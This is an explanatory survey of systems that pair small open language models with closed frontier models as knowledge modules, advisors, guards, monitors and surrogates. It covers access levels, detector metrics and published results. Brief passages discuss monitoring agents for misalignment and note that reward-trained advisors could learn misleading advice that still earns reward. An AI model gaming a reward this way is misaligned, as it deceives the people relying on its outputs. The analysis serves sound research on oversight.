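# Using small open models to steer, monitor or audit closed frontier models

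## How a small open model can be paired with a closed one

Some developers of large language models publish the numbers that make up their models, so anyone can download these open models, run them, retrain them and look inside, although the training data often stays secret. The most capable models are mostly closed, meaning the developer keeps the numbers on its own servers and sells access through an interface, or API, that takes text in and sends text back. A hospital, a tax-software firm or a safety researcher who wants to change how a closed model behaves, or to check on it, has to do so without access to those numbers. One way is to pair the closed model with a small open one, which might write advice into the closed model's prompt, screen its answers, or stand in for it in an experiment. The two models and the code that connects them form one system, and the user gets that system's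 answer.

People can take the small model apart. They cannot do the same with the closed one, which usually does most of the work.

### Inside a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, which changes its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

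At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains that a log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of those probabilities. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.5 has one of about −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has one of about −4.6.

A few such numbers can be surprisingly informative, for a reason that Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, set out. The model's last layer ends in a list of activations, z. Each token t has its own fixed list of weights, u_t, and multiplying the two together (a dot product) gives the token's raw score, z · u_t. To turn raw scores into log-probabilities, the model subtracts a constant C that depends on the scores of the entire vocabulary:

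log P(t) = z · u_t − C

An outsider who receives only the likeliest few tokens cannot work out C. But C is the same for every token, so it drops out of a difference:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no)

For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" is an exact reading of the model's internal state along one direction. If "yes" has probability 0.8 and "no" 0.1, the reading is log 8, or about 2.1. If deleting one sentence from the prompt lowers the reading to 0.5, that sentence mattered a good deal, even though someone who could see only the text would probably have received "yes" both times.

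### What outsiders can reach

Access comes in roughly four levels.

- **Text only.** The customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, sometimes with a summary of the model's reasoning.
- **Text with a few log-probabilities**, usually for the likeliest candidates at each step.
- **A fine-tuning service.** The customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy on its own servers. The customer can use the copy but never sees its weights.
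- **Full weights**, which is what makes a model open. Activations and the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary come with them.

Closed models have been moving towards the top of this list. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments on the grounds that neither gave users any log-probabilities, which was slightly overstated for GPT-5. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested the interface in March 2026 got the five most likely tokens from GPT-5.1, but mostly got only one from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 before the server returned an error. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities at all. Smaller models in the family may still provide some. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities unless they have switched the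 model's reasoning off, which GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow. Few people would want to study or steer a reasoning model only with its reasoning off.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns an empty field for them. Claude's own interface can return a summary of the model's reasoning.

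Google's Gemini models used to be an exception, giving users more access to log-probabilities. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer running a classifier on Gemini 3 and 3.1 reported that requests had stopped working that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user called J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. Someone who appeared to be on Google's staff replied that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

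OpenAI is also restricting fine-tuning. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model, and the company is winding down its self-serve service for older ones. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 2026, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to create new training jobs on 6 January 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on 14 January 2027. These are two of the three closed models that Chlenski and colleagues studied, so that part of their experiment will soon be hard for anyone outside OpenAI to repeat.

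### Five places for the small model

What an outsider can build depends on these levels, because the small model needs different things from the closed one in different positions.

| Position | What the small model does | What it needs from the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Writes background knowledge or advice into the prompt | Text |
| During generation | Shifts the probabilities of each next token | Log-probabilities at every step |
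| After | Labels answers as allowed or disallowed (a guard), or scores the record of an agent's actions for suspicion (a monitor) | Text |
| In training | Supplies labels or feedback that train the closed model | A fine-tuning service, or the developer's cooperation |
| Beside | Stands in for the closed model in experiments (a surrogate), or checks its answers (an auditor) | Text, and log-probabilities for finer comparisons |

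The positions are less fixed than they look in a table. For example, a guard can screen the user's prompt as well as the answer, and one system can use several small models at once.

The changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hardly affect advice, guards and monitors, because these work on text. Outsiders cannot shift probabilities during generation if the model doesn't return them, so only the developers can use this technique on GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Outsiders are also losing the ability to train OpenAI's models on a small model's labels. People can still study surrogates as closely as they like, but text-only access gives them a much coarser way to check whether the closed model resembles the surrogate.

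### One tax question, step by step

Suppose a system places an advisor before a closed model and a guard after it. The advisor is based on *How to Train Your Advisor*, in which Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write advice for closed ones. One of their tasks was to calculate how much income tax a person owes or is due back, given the person's tax profile and the full filing instructions. The guard and the figures are invented for this example, in which the user has one job and some freelance income.

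1. The connecting code puts the profile and the instructions into a prompt. The operator (whoever runs the combined system) can read all of it, code included.
2. The closed model drafts an answer, say a refund of $1,100. The operator gets the text and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The weights and activations stay out of reach.
3. The advisor takes in the question and the draft and writes a note: the draft leaves out self-employment tax on the freelance income, so recompute the total. Everything about this step is open. The operator can read the note, record the activations behind it, change a word in the profile and see how the note changes, or retrain the advisor.
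4. The closed model receives its own draft together with the note and writes a final answer: the user owes $200. Again the operator sees only text. Running this step several times with and without the note would show whether the note makes a difference. It would not show how the closed model used it.
5. The guard scores the question and the answer against a policy, and the code releases or blocks the answer depending on the score. The operator can inspect the guard as fully as the advisor.

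In the simplest version, the advisor writes its note before the closed model attempts the task. Asawa and colleagues found that having the closed model write a draft first worked better on complex tasks, and they say one reason is that this protects against harmful advice.

Reinforcement learning changed only the advisor's weights, with a reward of 1 if the closed model's final figure was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training therefore favours whatever text makes the closed model answer correctly more often. That text is probably sound tax advice, but a misleading note that led to the right figure would earn the same reward.

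A guard misses a different kind of error. If its policy covers only dangerous or abusive content, it will pass a polite answer that misstates a refund, and inspecting the guard's internals won't reveal the mistake.

The closed side may also include more than one model. For agent work with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs its own monitoring for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer or user intended), which can stop a conversation for review. An operator whose system halts in step 4 would be seeing the effect of this monitoring, which nobody outside OpenAI can examine.

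### Transparency and assurance

Transparency is the ability to inspect how a component works or why it gave a particular output. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that one can state, that a system will behave within given limits. Either can exist without the other, but writers on these pairings often conflate them because looking inside a system feels like a way of coming to trust it.

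Someone could know every weight in the tax advisor and still have no idea how often the combined system gets a refund wrong. They could estimate the error rate without looking inside either model by running a thousand tax returns with known answers through the whole system. If they found twenty errors, they would have decent grounds for expecting about 2% errors on similar returns. Asawa and colleagues describe their method as an interpretable way to optimise a closed model. That is a fair description of the advice, which anyone can read, but it doesn't cover the step in which the closed model turns the advice into a number.

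How much an operator can learn about the pair's output by looking inside the small model depends heavily on how much power that model has over the output. An advisor can only influence the closed model, which may follow a note, misread it or ignore it, so the operator needs separate evidence about which of these tends to happen. A guard with a veto can guarantee that every answer that reached a user scored below its threshold, whatever went on inside the closed model. But low-scoring answers may still be harmful, so somebody has to count the guard's mistakes. A surrogate has no power over the output, so everything learned from it depends on how closely the two models resemble each other.

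Test results can become outdated because the closed model can change afterwards. On 8 October 2026 Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, and requests for it now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI offers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and that model changed in August, October and November 2026. Customers can avoid those changes by choosing a fixed version, but this would not have protected them from an image-handling bug that degraded the results of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna until OpenAI fixed it in September. The company advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The small model changes only when its owner changes it, so an operator may be running the same small model it tested with a closed model that has since changed.

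### Counting a detector's mistakes

Guards and monitors are detectors, and a few standard measures describe how well they work. Suppose a guard scores each answer between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and is tested on nine answers whose correct labels are known.

- Four bad answers score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30.
- Five harmless answers score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

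With the threshold at 0.5, the guard flags three of the four bad answers, so its true-positive rate (the share of bad cases it flags) is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless answers, so its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four bad answers but raises the false-positive rate to 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarms but misses half of the bad answers.

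Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report a single figure that does not depend on it, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the bad answer scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

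A detector can have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless in practice, because bad cases are usually rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are bad, a guard with a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 20% flags 75 bad answers and 19,980 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to check about 267 flagged answers for each bad one found. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% without losing any detections would still leave 999 false alarms alongside the 75 bad answers. For a guard or monitor that runs on live traffic, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is usually more useful than AUROC.

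## Supplying background knowledge: Parametric Knowledge Guiding

The simplest thing a small model can add to a closed model's prompt is information that the closed model may lack. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an early system that does this, called PKG, in *Augmented Large Language Models with Parametric Knowledge Guiding*. "Parametric" means that the knowledge is stored in the small model's parameters, or weights, rather than in a searchable library. They built PKG because paying a provider to fine-tune a closed model was expensive and meant handing over private data. With PKG, a hospital, for example, can use its own machines to train a small open model on its documents, although whatever that model writes in reply to a question still goes to the provider in the prompt.

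### From training pairs to a prompt

The small model was LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. The closed model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, with up to 175 billion.

The training data consists of pairs of a question and a text that helps to answer it. For FM2, one of the four tasks, the model must mark claims as true or false. Luo and colleagues used about 10,400 of these claims with the evidence for or against each. They added 100,000 Wikipedia passages, treating the first sentence of each as the question and the rest as the text to produce. Every pair also included an instruction, which for FM2 was to generate a background document that supports or refutes the statement. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to reproduce the background texts token by token, without involving the closed model.

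The connecting code first sends each new claim to LLaMA-7B. One test claim described *The Natural* as a book about a boxer, Roy Hobbs, who wins a heavyweight title. LLaMA-7B wrote that Hobbs is a baseball player who recovers after a woman shoots him. The code pastes that passage above the claim, adds a line asking whether the claim is true or false, and sends the prompt to text-davinci-002, whose reply is the system's answer.

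In symbols, with question Q, passage K and answer A:

K = the passage that maximises P_small(K | Q)

A = the answer that maximises P_closed(A | K, Q)

Neither line has a term for whether K is true. LLaMA-7B generates the most probable passage given its training, and on an obscure question that passage may well be false.

### Two other ways to get background text

The usual alternative is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best match to the prompt. Luo and colleagues tried BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and REPLUG, which uses a trained search model. They argue that search models compare questions and documents too superficially. REPLUG retrieved a page about a *Babylon 5* television film for a question about when episode 5 of the game *Batman: The Enemy Within* came out, while LLaMA-7B generated a table of all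 five episodes with their directors and release dates.

But LLaMA-7B's table has no source, so a reader who wants to check it has to start from scratch. If a retrieved page is wrong, the reader can find out who wrote it and when.

The other alternative is to have the closed model write a background document and then put that document in the prompt, as a method called GenRead does. This needs no second model, but it can't supply facts the closed model never learned.

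| Percentage correct | FM2 (claims) | NQ-Table (facts found in tables) | MedMC-QA (medical exams) | ScienceQA (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 alone | 59.4 | 16.9 | 44.4 | 71.7 |
| With REPLUG | 65.9 | 24.3 | not tested | not tested |
| With GenRead | 65.5 | 23.5 | 44.4 | 72.1 |
| With PKG | 67.3 | 28.8 | 47.4 | 80.8 |

PKG came first on all four datasets, but its lead over REPLUG on FM2 was only about 19 of 1,380 claims, which could be chance. BM25 barely helped on NQ-Table (17.1%). Asking the closed model to reason step by step raised its NQ-Table score to 21.4% but lowered its MedMC-QA score to 41.5%.

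The large gain on ScienceQA is harder to interpret. Many of the questions come with a picture, and Luo and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B an image encoder, whereas text-davinci-002 could read only text. The background passages also tend to contain the answer. In one example, LLaMA-7B ended its passage by stating that May is the wettest month in Christchurch, which was the correct option, though a few sentences earlier it had called the same option incorrect. The baselines don't include LLaMA-7B answering on its own, so it is unclear how often text-davinci-002 did more than copy LLaMA-7B's answer.

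Both models were superseded long ago, so these scores don't show how much such a module would add to a closed model today. People still use the design and still argue that it makes the system more transparent.

### What a reader of the passage learns

That argument is partly right, since an operator can read the passage before it goes out and correct it, block it, or keep it for an audit.

A generated passage can look fine even when it is false. When asked who won Game 4 of the 2000 NBA Finals, LLaMA-7B produced a neat table in which the Los Angeles Lakers lost 89–78 to the Portland Trail Blazers. The Lakers actually won that game, against the Indiana Pacers.

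Bad passages also lower the closed model's score. When Luo and colleagues replaced LLaMA-7B with smaller open models from the OPT family, the closed model scored between 31.7% and 34.4% on MedMC-QA, compared with 44.4% without any module. Even a good passage may not help. PKG's tables raised text-davinci-002 to 28.8% on NQ-Table, but text-curie-001, a smaller closed model from OpenAI, scored 0.1% with the same module. Reading the tables alone would not have been enough to predict this difference.

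A later system, *Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023), used 25 small models, each trained on a different body of text, and added a filter that compares their passages with Wikipedia pages. Of the three filters they tried, this one contributed most to accuracy. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that reference pages often don't yet support recent facts, so they had the filter choose at random among the better-scoring passages, favouring higher scores. The filter is therefore weakest on recent facts, which are a large part of the reason to use a knowledge module. Another version first prompts the closed model to say whether it needs more information, but the model sometimes answered no and then got the question wrong.

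*BLADE* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) brings the large model into the training. The small model first studies legal or medical texts. It then trains on passages that the large model wrote after being given the right answer, keeping only those that later enabled the large model to answer correctly. Finally, a search procedure adjusts a few vectors placed before the small model's input to maximise the large model's accuracy. On a set of Chinese legal questions, this raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 19.4% to 25.5%. With the open model ChatGLM2-6B as the large model, studying legal texts alone left the pair slightly worse than ChatGLM2-6B by itself (24.9% against 25.3%), and the two later steps raised the pair's accuracy to 28.0%. Tailoring passages to the large model evidently helps. But this training selects passages for their effect on the answer, not for their truth, a weakness it shares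 with using reinforcement learning to train a model to give advice.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, stopped giving the large model a readable passage. Their small model still writes one, but the system compresses the activations behind it into four vectors and feeds those to the large model, which therefore needs open weights. An auditor could print the passage, but it isn't what the large model receives. The method beat BLADE on both of their specialist subjects. It also barely changed the large model's general-knowledge score (42.4%, against 42.2% for the large model alone), whereas BLADE's passages lowered it to 34.0%.

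### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

A closed model also has facts from training stored in its weights. If the passage contradicts those facts, which source determines the answer?

When a passage in the prompt contradicts what a current model knows, the model mostly follows the passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models didn't know all the answers, but that explains little of this result. GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right unaided, and it still switched on 98.2% of those in a variant where the prompt also included its earlier answer.

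Two changes to the prompt made a difference. The first was including the model's own answer as an earlier turn in the conversation. With this change, Claude adopted the false claim 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. The rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 were lower on well-known subjects (71.7% and 71.0%) than on obscure ones (both about 95%). The second change was an instruction to the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. On a subset of 100 questions, this cut the rate to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude and 11.8% for Gemini. The instruction was far less effective with the open models in the study, with rates of 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3.

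That instruction worked much less well in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge while showing it a passage. The model scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its parametric knowledge, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% with implausible passages. The plausible passages were real texts on questions with more than one acceptable answer, so some of the switching may have been reasonable. Even so, an operator shouldn't count on the instruction, because a knowledge module's output is much closer to a fluent paragraph than to one bald sentence. Memory can also interfere when the model is supposed to rely on the passage. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points if the passage was implausible.

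True passages can also mislead a model. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions that each model had already answered correctly. A false passage made them switch to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time. A true passage about the wrong year, place or entity, such as one giving the minimum wage a year later, did so 29.3% of the time, and fact-checking would not catch it. When the models were also given the correct passage, these true passages misled them only 0.9% of the time, but false passages still did so 21.0% of the time, and 38.1% when they came before the correct one. The models had 8 to 32 billion weights and answered without reasoning first, so the rates may not apply to closed models.

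The closed model should sometimes follow a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training. Feng and colleagues trained one module on news about the 2022 US midterm elections, which were too recent to be in the training data of Codex, their closed model. In the 88 races where the incumbent did not win re-election, Codex named the right winner in one on its own and in 77 with the module's passages. A module is useful because the closed model readily adopts its passages, but this also lets the module's mistakes into the closed model's answers.

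Access to the large model's weights might not be enough to predict whether it will follow the context or its own memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the components that draw information from other parts of the text. Some heads seemed to favour the context and others the memory, but they could swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

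### Testing with a corrupted passage

An outsider with only text access can still measure how much the passage matters. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which concerns conflicts in code generation, describes the basic procedure. The tester asks the question alone, asks it again with a context that contradicts the first answer, and records whether the new answer matches the model's memory, the context or neither. Adding a run with a correct passage makes this a test of a knowledge module. As in the design of Wang and colleagues, the two passages should differ only in the answer they state.

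Take the basketball question again. The correct passage is "The Los Angeles Lakers beat the Indiana Pacers in Game 4 of the 2000 NBA Finals." The corrupted one swaps the two teams. (LLaMA-7B's invented table would make a messier test, because it also names the wrong opponent and a model might reject it for that reason.) The possible outcomes include these:

| No passage | Correct passage | Corrupted passage | Likely explanation |
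|---|---|---|---|
| Lakers | Lakers | Pacers | The passage overrides memory, so the module's errors will get through. |
| Lakers | Lakers | Lakers | Memory decides. The correct passage was unnecessary and doesn't explain the answer. |
| Doesn't know | Lakers | Pacers | The passage supplies the answer, whether true or false. |
| Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | The closed model makes no use of the passage. |
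| Lakers | Lakers | Reports a conflict | The model detects the contradiction, and the code could send the question to a person. |

An operator who tried only correct passages would see "Lakers" in four of the five rows and might conclude that the module was working in all four.

One question is weak evidence, so the operator would run a few hundred, several times each, and count how often the closed model accepts a false passage. The questions should resemble the ones the system will get. A module exists to supply facts that the closed model lacks, and in those cases the model has learned nothing that contradicts a false passage. A test on famous facts would therefore make the closed model look more resistant than it will be in use.

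The count then gives a rough estimate of how often the module causes wrong answers. Suppose that experts check a sample of the module's passages and find 6% of them false, and that the closed model adopts 95% of corrupted passages. If it adopts the module's own errors at the same rate, the module will make about 5.7% of the system's answers wrong (0.06 × 0.95). Passages are easy to check because the module is open, but the operator can measure the adoption rate only by running the closed model, and has to measure it again whenever that model changes.

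## Giving case-by-case advice: Advisor Models

A knowledge passage gives the closed model facts, while advice covers how to handle a particular case, for example by adding the self-employment tax, keeping a review under ten words, or searching the code for a certain name first. A fixed prompt can also include advice, but the text is the same for every case. In Advisor Models, a method that Asawa and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a small open model (the advisor) reads each case and writes new advice for it. The advisor learns from how well the closed model performs with that advice, so nobody has to write example advice.

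### The training loop

A typical advisor was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights, and a typical closed model was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each training case goes through four steps.

1. The advisor writes several notes, say eight, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. The closed model answers the case once with each note in its prompt.
3. A program scores the answers, or another model does if the goal is something like a reading level.
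4. The training algorithm compares the scores and changes the advisor's weights. The closed model stays as it was.

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which grades each note against the others for the same case. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AdviSD*, a Google study that builds on Advisor Models, write the grade, or advantage, of a note whose answer earned reward R as

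advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that two of eight notes lead to the right tax figure and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful notes get an advantage of about 1.73 each and the failed ones about −0.58. The update makes the first two notes more likely and the other six less likely.

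If all eight notes succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the advisor learns nothing from that case. This is presumably why Asawa and colleagues dropped programming problems that the closed model had failed in all five unaided attempts, which cut one training set from 100 problems to 56.

GRPO gives every token in a note the same advantage. If a note contains one useful sentence and one false but harmless sentence, and the answer is right, training reinforces both. The score is also noisy, because the closed model may respond differently to the same note. Averaging several answers per note would reduce the noise, but Asawa and colleagues found it too expensive. Even without averaging, 200 cases, 20 passes through the data and eight notes per case require 32,000 calls to the closed model. They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they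 trained with cheap closed models, then moved the finished advisors to stronger ones.

### When the advisor speaks

In the two-step design, the advisor sees only the case. In the three-step design, which Asawa and colleagues used for the tax task, the advisor comments on the closed model's draft. The draft gives the advisor something specific to check, but generating it doubles the number of calls to the closed model once the system is deployed. During training, the operator can generate the drafts once and reuse them.

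The multi-turn design is for agents, which take many actions before they finish. After every five actions, Asawa and colleagues had the advisor read the latest actions and their results and write a new note. They also tried letting the closed model choose when to consult the advisor, but it rarely did, and they couldn't train it to do so more often because they could train only the advisor.

Later systems time the advice differently. Agrawal and colleagues let the advisor decide before each of the agent's responses whether to say anything. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can decide when to seek help, so the reluctance that Asawa and colleagues saw may not be general.

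### Taxes, translation, bugs and preferences

| Task and measure | Closed model | Alone | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | not reported | 85.6 |
| Kalamang to English, similarity to a reference translation (0–100) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | not reported | 47.8 |
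| Fixing bugs, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | not reported | 26.3 |

In each pair of rows, the first closed model is the one that took part in training.

The tax problems are the 100 in the easiest level of a benchmark called RuleArena. Asawa and colleagues trained on 75 and tested on the other 25, so the trained advisor's gain of 12 points for GPT-4.1 mini amounts to three more correct tax returns on average, and its gain for GPT-5.2 to between four and five. All the percentages are multiples of 1/125, which suggests that they ran each problem five times. Repeated runs average out the closed model's randomness, but they don't show how the advisor would do on a different 25 returns. An earlier version of the paper used GPT-5, whose score rose from 31.2% to 53.6%. The paper's abstract on ICML's website still gives this as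 a 71% improvement.

The untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by almost 13 points, so the closed model doesn't reliably ignore bad notes. The comparison is also incomplete, because the advised model gets two attempts at each return while the unadvised model gets one, and Asawa and colleagues don't report what happens if the closed model revises its draft without a note.

Kalamang is a language with very little written material. The closed model has to translate a sentence using translations of some of its fragments. An advisor trained on 200 sentences raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, compared with 51.6 for a human expert. GEPA, a tool that repeatedly rewrites one fixed prompt, did not improve the score (33.0). GPT-5 was already much better at the task and gained only 1.6 points from the advisor.

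The same task was also tested with an open model, Qwen2.5 7B, in place of the closed one. Training Qwen directly with reinforcement learning raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. A 3-billion-weight advisor raised the score to 39.0, about 70% of that gain, without changing Qwen's weights.

For the agent task, Asawa and colleagues used bug reports for a single Python library, Tenacity, keeping 49 for testing. An attempt scored 0 if it left the bug unfixed and 0.5 plus up to 0.5 for speed if it fixed it, so a fix in 20 steps scored 0.75 and one in 10 steps scored 0.875. The untrained advisor made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster, but the share of bugs it fixed fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought the share back to 61.2% and kept most of the speed gain.

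Asawa and colleagues write in their abstract that the advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 24.6%, but in their results the steps fell from 31.7 to 26.3, a cut of 17%. The 24.6% matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 19.1 steps to 14.4. A 17% cut without fixing fewer bugs is still useful, but that figure excludes the advisor's own computation. The bugs also all came from one library, so we can't tell whether the advice would help with another.

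The largest effects came from hidden preferences. In one experiment, each user wanted book or film reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, which the models weren't told. The reward was 1 for an exact match and fell as the error grew (a 20-word review for someone who wanted 10 earned 0.5). With the advisor, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.94. The advisor also learned users' preferred reading levels, and 99.6% of reviews matched them. It did better than a prompt that listed every user's preferences. With 100 users, that prompt barely helped, scoring 0.63, compared with 0.62 without it and 0.85 with the advisor. A stricter comparison would have put only the current user's preference in the prompt.

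On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, training the advisor brought no significant gain. Asawa and colleagues explain that the advisor had nothing to learn there that GPT-4o mini hadn't already learned. That is plausible, but the score would be the same if the advisor's notes had contained good ideas and GPT-4o mini had failed to use them.

### Moving an advisor to another closed model

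Advisors write ordinary language, so an operator can connect one to a different closed model without retraining the advisor. Besides the transfers to GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Asawa and colleagues transferred advisors between different companies' models. The bug-fixing advisor, trained with Gemini, cut GPT-5's average number of steps from 8.1 to 7.1. The review-length advisor, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.433 to 0.836.

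They say an advisor helps most with the model it trained with. The tax result is an exception, since GPT-5.2 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini, but with only 25 returns this may be luck. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with newer models, training one set of advisors with Gemini 3.7 Flash and another with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Advisors moved from one model family to the other still helped, but less than advisors trained for the model they were advising.

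Other work from 2026 also finds that advisors can help models they weren't trained with. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight critic with one model, and it improved that model and three others. *RLPE* (2026) describes a 9-billion-weight advisor that reads ten records of a model's behaviour and writes a prompt for that model. Its prompts improve models far larger than those it trained with.

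An advisor used outside the task it was trained on may lower a model's scores. When Asawa and colleagues gave models an advisor trained on an unrelated task, scores on other benchmarks didn't fall, and they expect frontier models to ignore irrelevant advice. But when Agrawal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a simulated airline service desk, notes from an untrained Qwen3-8B lowered its score from 87.3% to 77.3%. With an advisor trained in the style of Advisor Models on other tool-use tasks, it scored 82.7%, although the runs varied a good deal. Plausible notes about the task at hand are probably harder to ignore than notes about something else.

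### Matryoshka Pilot and ExecTune

*Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier trained an open model, Llama-3-8B, to guide closed ones. Depending on the task, the small model breaks maths problems into parts, writes plans for household tasks, or summarises a user's history. Its training can start with imitating guidance from a stronger model. It then writes several pieces of guidance for each task, and the system sorts them by whether the closed model succeeded. A method called direct preference optimization makes the successful guidance more likely relative to the failed guidance. The updated model then writes new guidance, and the process repeats.

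As in Advisor Models, guidance is judged only by its outcome. This training raised GPT-3.5's success rate in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, from 81.3% to 96.3%. Judging by the percentages for each task type, 16 of the 20 extra successes came from tasks where the agent has to examine an object, so training seems mainly to have fixed one weakness in the plans.

Li and colleagues also connected a small model trained with GPT-4o mini to other closed models. On one task, choosing film tags to suit a user, its guidance raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 36.8% to 50.4%. Guidance from the small model without the preference training raised it to 50.5%, so the gain on this task came from having a summary of the user's history rather than from the preference training.

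Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, argue that earlier guides often write strategies that the closed model can't carry out. Their own guide is Qwen3-1.7B. In the first stage, a strong model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) proposes a strategy for each training problem and the target model tries it. If the attempt fails, the strong model revises the strategy. The guide learns to imitate the strategies that worked. The second stage uses GRPO with this reward:

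reward = V × (R + β + γJ − κH)

V is 1 if the strategy is in the required format and 0 otherwise. R is the closed model's score on the task. J is a judge model's rating of the strategy, which is zero if the strategy gives away the final answer. H is how much worse the closed model did with the strategy than without it, or zero if it did no worse. The Greek letters are fixed numbers.

| Percentage correct | GSM8K (school maths) | KodCode (programming) | HumanEval (programming) |
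|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model alone | 70.9 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| With an untrained guide | 73.5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Trained as in Advisor Models | 84.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| ExecTune | 93.6 | 84.0 | 91.5 |

The closed models were Claude 3.5 Haiku for maths and Claude 3 Haiku for programming, both old and small. ExecTune clearly outperformed Advisor Models, but its training also used a much stronger model, which Advisor Models doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. Qwen3-1.7B scored 73.4% on GSM8K by itself, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is odd to call it the weaker model in maths.

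Lingam and colleagues call their central quantity executability, and describe it as the probability that the closed model can faithfully follow a strategy. Their formal definition is different. For a problem s and a strategy z, it is

q(s, z) = probability of good execution, given s and z

and good execution means an outcome such as passing the tests. They average this over the guide's strategies to get a number α, and prove that a small 1 − α keeps the pair close to a strong model. For a programming exercise marked right or wrong, though, α is just the pair's success rate, and obviously no model can beat that by more than 1 − α.

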